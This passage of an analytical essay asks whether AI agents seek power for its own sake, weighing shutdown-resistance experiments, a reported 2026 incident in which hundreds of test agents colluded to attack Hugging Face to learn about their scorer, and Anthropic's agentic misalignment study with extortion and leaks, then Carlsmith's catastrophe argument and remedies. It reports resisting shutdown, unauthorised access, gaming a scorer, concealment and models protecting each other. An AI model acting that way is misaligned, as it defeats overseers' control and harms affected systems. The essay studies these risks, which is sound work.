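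This counts against the simple view that reinforcement learning steadily makes a model more inclined to seek power. But it is a poor test of Turner's argument, because premise 3 is about tasks that involve gaining power, and solving an equation usually doesn't. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning of this kind may create less pressure towards open-ended power-seeking than broader kinds. A fairer test would follow a model as it learned to do jobs that require money, permissions or staff.

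There are also reasons to be cautious about these numbers. With only 76 tasks, one answer changes the rate by about 1.3 points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on about 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. A model that writes an argument for avoiding shutdown also may not have any goal that the argument would serve.

### Models that avoid being switched off

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiments on shutdown. A model worked through a series of simple questions, and partway through it learned that asking for the next question would cause its computer to shut down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5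 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task.

A system that wanted power for its own sake would value survival, but in Palisade's set-up survival was also useful for the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in that set-up and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team told the model plainly that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes similar changes of wording that Palisade had tried. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

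One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* thought "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation, because the model may recognise that staying on would help with many goals but not find this a strong enough reason to disobey a clear order. This is a good objection, because obedience shows only that any motive to stay on was weaker than the instruction to stop. An employee who goes home when her manager tells her to may still have wanted to stay.

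But the commenter's explanation is also instrumental, so the dispute doesn't provide evidence of a final goal of survival. Another contributor distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, from a general inclination to preserve itself. They thought the case gave little evidence of the general inclination. One way to test for that inclination would be to announce the shutdown after the last question, when the model has nothing left to finish.

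It is also unclear how common the resistance is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, powerful AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained a good deal of unauthorised access. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

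The usual trigger was a task that couldn't be completed in the intended way, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of its tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed an automatic scorer would check their methods. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face.

The investigators had AI tools classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

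| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

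The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to wanting capacity for its own sake. But since 97 of the 100 agents were interested in the scorer, at least 63 of those 66 were too, and credentials would have helped them investigate it. For about 60 of the 100, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer or getting access to its code. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

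One leading agent's conduct also looks instrumental. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the program it had to attack. After other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running. An agent that valued access in itself would have had a reason to continue.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents feared. They could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the power they gained at Hugging Face was useless for their tasks. This doesn't mean they pass the first test for intrinsic power-seeking, because they didn't know the power was useless and still sought it for the sake of their tasks.

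Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. They hoped to find something interesting and share it. This fits Turner's prediction that agents will seek power in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan, but an agent that had run out of better ideas might also behave this way.

### Sacrifices for the group

Some of the agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their chances of completing their own tasks but would help the others learn more about the scorer, and several ended their runs early as a result. Others built tools that only their peers could use. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents were often keen to make the whole group more capable even when this didn't help with their own task.

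This is the strongest evidence from the incident that any of the agents wanted power for something other than their own tasks. But the power was for the group, and most of the group's projects were aimed at passing the test. Some volunteers also thought they had already lost. One agent with a lot of its budget left hesitated, then agreed, reasoning that its own prospects might be close to zero. Another called off an experiment on the scorer because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. The sacrifices also count against the idea that these agents had their own survival or power as an overriding final goal, since an agent that ended its run gave up both.

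A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If that explains the sacrifices, the incident may partly parallel Turner's argument, with cooperation in place of power. Developers would have rewarded agents for helping each other where it was useful, and the agents would have kept helping where nobody wanted it. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a guess.

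The incident provides little evidence on the other two tests. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so nobody could see what it would have done with free time. Because the agents in the investigation were all working on the same kind of task, their behaviour doesn't show whether they would seek power to serve unrelated goals.

Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any misalignment researchers had publicly documented before, both in the agents' motives and in what they achieved. Someone who replied to her essay suggested a simpler description, in which the system tries extremely hard to complete its task and finds communication, concealment and influence over the scorer useful for that. The two views are compatible, because an agent that doesn't want power for its own sake can still do serious damage while trying to pass a test.

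### Playing a part

Language models learn from human writing, including novels about rebellious machines and memoirs by ambitious politicians. A model might therefore seek power because a character in its situation would, rather than because power is one of its final goals or because it has inferred that power would be useful.

This explanation is especially hard to rule out in a study of "agentic misalignment" by the AI company Anthropic. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarise it, models in fictional corporate scenarios, some of which threatened them with replacement, resorted to extortion, leaked information and refused instructions. Whether the models thought they were in a test also affected what they did. The extortion could come from imitating fiction, where a threatened insider with damaging information is a familiar figure, or from the instrumental reason such a scenario gives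 the model to avoid being replaced.

Imitation might also explain why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on research from the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they knew that others existed. The models may have learned this from human data, since people often try to save relatives and even strangers. The researchers also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, which wouldn't involve a desire for power either.

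The messages from the Hugging Face incident can be read the same way. The agents celebrated finding each other, and Cotra says they pressed one another to accept sacrifices "in a very human way". They had plenty of human examples to draw on. But a message's resemblance to human writing doesn't show whether the agent was also reasoning about how to pass its test.

Researchers can test for role-play by changing the story while keeping the incentives the same. In *Instrumental Choices*, adding talk of existential stakes to the tasks lowered the rate of shortcuts by half a percentage point, whereas making the shortcut useless nearly eliminated shortcuts, so dramatic language doesn't seem to have caused them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also searched the transcripts for signs that models suspected a test. They found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and in ten of those the model didn't take the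 shortcut. They accept that a model might have suspicions it doesn't express, and that role-play might be a deep feature of how models work, whatever the prompt says.

Role-play would not always be harmless. If a model played an ambitious character in every task, including when it had real money to spend and nobody was watching, it would be hard to distinguish from a system with a final goal of power.

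### Looking for a motive inside the model

None of these results rules out an intrinsic desire for power. Most come from situations where power was useful for the task, so a system with such a desire would behave much like one without it. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is more informative, but it is mainly evidence against a strong, indiscriminate desire for the particular kinds of power available. A weaker desire could stay hidden until a system found something more valuable to take, or until its instructions stopped forbidding power-seeking.

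Turner thinks developers face a similar problem during training. They can reward an agent for its results or for the steps it takes, but an agent that gains power to complete its task and one that gains power as an end in itself may take the same steps and get the same results. He is therefore interested in basing the reward partly on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works, because these might differ between the two agents even when their actions don't.

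Such a method would have to distinguish seeking access for a task from seeking it as a final goal. This may be difficult because both involve representing the access and how to get it. Researchers could start by training one model on tasks that reward gathering power and another on tasks that reward gathering only what it needs. They could then check whether the first model took power it had no use for, even when this made it do worse at its task, and whether anything in its activations predicted when it would do so.

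## Would a constitutive aim at power make catastrophe more likely?

The best-known argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), relies on power being useful and doesn't assume that any system wants it for its own sake. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes this explicit in its restatement of the argument, on which misaligned systems will seek power "in order to achieve their goals". Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that a system might come to want power for its own sake, perhaps because gaining it was correlated with good performance in training, but he sets that possibility aside. If the power thesis held for machines, every AI agent would want power for its own sake.

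### Carlsmith's argument

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. Those models represent the effects of gaining power over people fairly accurately.

Carlsmith makes six claims about what will happen by 2070. The labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The percentages are Carlsmith's credences from 2021, each assuming the earlier claims are true.

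| Label | Premise | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
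| Disempowerment | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% |

Multiplying the credences gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried lower and higher credences, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

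He thinks losing control of such a system would differ from an ordinary industrial accident because the system would be trying to get around the people who wanted to stop it, and it might be better at planning than they were. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### Which premises would change?

The power thesis would not affect the possibility premise, because that depends on the pace of AI research. A system can have all three of the properties Carlsmith lists without having anything like a drive.

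Incentives might weaken slightly, but only if developers believed the thesis. A company that expected every agent to want power would have some reason to sell tools that don't plan. But Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly. If customers want tables and the cheapest ones to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though everyone would prefer safer ones. If planning made AI much more useful, there would likewise be incentives to build planners that wanted power.

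Alignment difficulty would probably increase the most. Carlsmith imagines an AI that is supposed to send electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, sends it to only one. This could do a lot of harm, but the system doesn't try to take over more computers or stop engineers from overruling it. He thinks training might produce planners like this, which pursue the wrong goal but never consider gaining power, though he suspects this would be hard because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful. If every agent aimed at power, this system would have a motive to seek it even in storms when gaining power would help neither town. Engineers would have to find a harmless way for the system to satisfy that motive, or give it something it cared about more.

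Whether a constitutive aim at power made power-seeking more likely would depend on how strong the aim was and what kind of power it was for. If all agents had such an aim, even quite feeble ones might reveal it, which would give people an early warning. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give "warning shots", such as lying to people or breaking out of a test environment, while people can still correct them. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably one.

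But developers might not be able to fix the problem once they saw it. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect. If nothing could remove an agent's aim at power, training against power-seeking could at best teach the agent restraint. It might instead teach the agent to hide its aim, and developers might be unable to tell which it had learned.

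Whether AI systems disempower people depends mainly on what the systems can do. A system that wants power still has to be able to get past a bank's security, for example, and Carlsmith stresses that even very capable systems might struggle to hide their activities or get enough computers. But an aim at power could still matter. Carlsmith expects people to have AI systems that help them detect and contain the dangerous ones, and if the power thesis is true, these helpers would aim at power too. They might fight the dangerous systems instead of joining them, but people could still be disempowered, just as humans have far more power than chimpanzees even though, as Carlsmith notes, no single human rules the world.

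A truce would also be less stable. Carlsmith considers whether people could share power with AI systems they could no longer correct, but he doubts this would last if the systems had long-term goals. A permanent aim at power would be another reason to doubt that it would last.

The last premise, catastrophe, concerns how bad the outcome would be, which the power thesis doesn't settle. The thesis also doesn't affect other routes to catastrophe. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the raw power it would confer, rather than the chance that it would escape control, partly because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. A perfectly obedient system might help a terrorist design a weapon. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't include cases in which AI empowers the wrong people.

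### An assumption about what AI systems want

The power thesis would give Carlsmith's argument a substantial assumption about what AI systems are like and what they want, which its critics say it lacks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a worrying way without making such assumptions.

A constitutive aim at power would also help answer two objections in Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The first is that the theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the choices designers will make. A constitutive aim would be present whatever designers chose, so long as they built an agent. The second is that the arguments treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. An agent that aimed at power could understand those reasons and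 still have its aim.

But the thesis doesn't specify how the agent would weigh that aim against the reasons. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes two ways in which a system's values could be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The system might give far too little weight to people's loss of power, or it might want something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that loss. An aim at power would be a case of the latter only if it were strong enough.

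### How much would the thesis add?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the thesis could change an estimate of risk. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 5% chance that the power thesis is true of capable AI systems. She thinks the chance of high-impact power-seeking is 90% if the thesis is true, but only 30% if it is false, because she doubts that power would be useful enough to tempt most systems. Her overall estimate is:

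0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33

That is 33%, compared with 30% if she ruled the thesis out. Her brother Omar agrees with her about the thesis but finds instrumental convergence convincing, so he uses 80% in place of 30%:

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.805

His estimate is 80.5%, so the thesis adds 3 percentage points to Nadia's estimate but only half a point to his. The thesis therefore matters most to people who doubt instrumental convergence, though they may well doubt the power thesis too.

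The 90% figure is generous, since the thesis doesn't imply that the aim is strong or that it is for a dangerous kind of power. If Nadia thought other goals would nearly always outweigh the aim, she might lower the 90% to 35%, which would make her overall estimate 30.25%. If she thought AI systems would aim at overcoming resistance, and would keep people strong to have worthy opponents, she might lower it to 20%. Her overall estimate would then be 29.5%, and learning that the thesis was true would reduce it to 20%.

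Suppose the thesis, if true, would raise Carlsmith's credences for alignment difficulty and power-seeking to 90% each and leave the other four unchanged. Someone certain of the thesis would put the chance of catastrophe at about 16%, roughly three times Carlsmith's original figure. Someone who gave the thesis a 5% chance, and otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, would put the chance of catastrophe at about 5.7%, only about half a percentage point above the original.

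### Does the thesis prove too much?

Katsafanas holds that every human action aims at power. Yet most people never try to rule anyone, and hardly any seek world domination, so it is unclear why we should expect machines with the same aim to seek it.

One reply is that rough equality and limited means hold people back. Carlsmith makes a similar point in defence of instrumental convergence. Most people are about as capable as those around them, laws and social pressure restrain them, and they have moral objections to many ways of gaining power. It makes little sense for most of them to devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. For a system far more capable than any human, a great deal of power might be as easy to get as that cheque.

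This is a good reason not to take much comfort from how people behave now. But the cheque example supports instrumental convergence better than it supports the power thesis. Starting a company involves plenty of resistance and picking up a cheque involves almost none, so if people strongly wanted to overcome resistance, more of them should prefer the company, at least when they had a fair chance of success. They would rather have the cheque, which suggests they want what the money can do for them.

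Limited means also can't be the whole explanation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that most people find world domination unappealing as well as out of reach. If pressing a button gave someone permanent control over humanity, some people would press it, perhaps telling themselves that somebody worse would get there first. Many others would surely refuse, because they would hate the job or think it wrong to take it.

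Katsafanas could say that these people do aim at power but satisfy the aim through squash, crosswords and careers. This would explain why they refuse, but it would also make the aim much less frightening, because a machine might satisfy it in similar ways. To predict that machines would be more dangerous than people, a defender of the argument would need to identify another difference between the two. Machines might lack our moral scruples, for example, or be so capable that only governments could challenge them. The forecast would then depend heavily on that difference.

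Still, the objection is weaker than it seems, because it concerns typical people. A few very ambitious people can start a war, and others' ability to fight back is often what stops them. If one AI system became much stronger than everyone else, nobody could stop it this way, so its particular aims would matter enormously. Companies also run many copies of the same model, and a thousand copies might all make the same choice about whether to press the button, while a thousand people would choose differently from one another.

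### Different remedies

Carlsmith divides the ways of preventing dangerous power-seeking into controlling a system's objectives, capabilities, and circumstances. Some of these would work less well if aiming at power were part of being an agent.

| Remedy | If power is only a means | If every agent aims at power |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system short-term goals | Leaves little time to gain power and use it | The aim returns with each new task |
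| Train it to accept correction | Works if it cares enough about deferring to people | Works only while deference outweighs the aim |
| Supply what its task needs | Removes much of the motive to seek more | Leaves the aim in place |
| Limit its abilities and options | Makes power harder to get | Makes power harder to get |
| Build a system that isn't an agent | Removes the planning that leads it to seek power | Removes the aim |
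| Offer it harmless challenges | Has little effect | Might satisfy the aim |

Short-term goals help because a system that has to finish its work by Friday gains little from a plan that pays off next year. Carlsmith adds that such a system would be more likely to give up power it no longer needed. But people also want machines to do long-term work, such as running factories and managing long experiments.

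A system can accept correction without sharing all its designers' values. As Carlsmith says, a house-cleaning robot needn't know anyone's views on politics. It could shut down or ask for help when something happened that its designers hadn't planned for. An agent with a constitutive aim at power could do this too, but it would always have a motive not to.

Limiting an AI's abilities and options can work whatever its reason for wanting power. Carlsmith suggests that an AI that is brilliant at one kind of science but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more generally capable AI, and much less dangerous. He also describes hiring Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work, keeps him out of the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. These precautions make sense whether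 Bob wants the money to buy a boat or just likes having it. But they would fail if Bob were good enough at hacking, and AI companies have strong incentives to make their systems more capable.

If a system wanted resistance to overcome, some precautions could backfire. Emptying a safe will discourage a thief, but not someone whose hobby is opening safes, and a better lock may attract them. Similarly, improved security might make a computer a more attractive target for a system driven to break into computers.

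Building systems that aren't agents would avoid the problem, but it might mean giving up a lot of useful planning. Carlsmith thinks collections of specialised tools could do much of the work instead, though he warns that a well-coordinated collection might behave like an agent. On Katsafanas's account, the aim at power comes from drives, so developers might be able to keep the planning and leave out the drives.

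Directing the aim at harmless challenges would be a version of Thorstad's Dreamland, though counting sheep wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted resistance. Such an agent would need problems that became harder as it improved, and mathematics might supply them for a very long time. The designers would still have to stop it from taking other people's computers to work on theorems.

Nobody knows for certain whether a capable system would want power only as a means, but limiting what it can do helps either way.

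### Would it be bad if AI took power?

Someone can predict that AI systems will take power without judging that this would be bad. Land and Le both expect advanced AI to want power, but neither regards this as simply a disaster to prevent. Thorstad mentions several other reasons to deny that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Some philosophers hold that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, so a future without them would be no worse. Others think our descendants might suffer, or that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

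Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He doubts that greater intelligence would lead AI systems to adopt better goals. If engineers programmed a system to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent wouldn't make it try to win or to reduce poverty. He accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and that such systems might be entitled to political rights. But he wants people to choose this knowingly, not have it forced on them by systems they can't control.

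The normative half of Katsafanas's theory wouldn't settle the matter either. If every agent has a reason to pursue power, an AI system that seized control of a country would have had some reason to do so, but it doesn't follow that anyone else should welcome the result. Both players in a chess match have a reason to win, and neither has to be pleased when the other does. People are agents too, so the theory would also give them a reason to resist.
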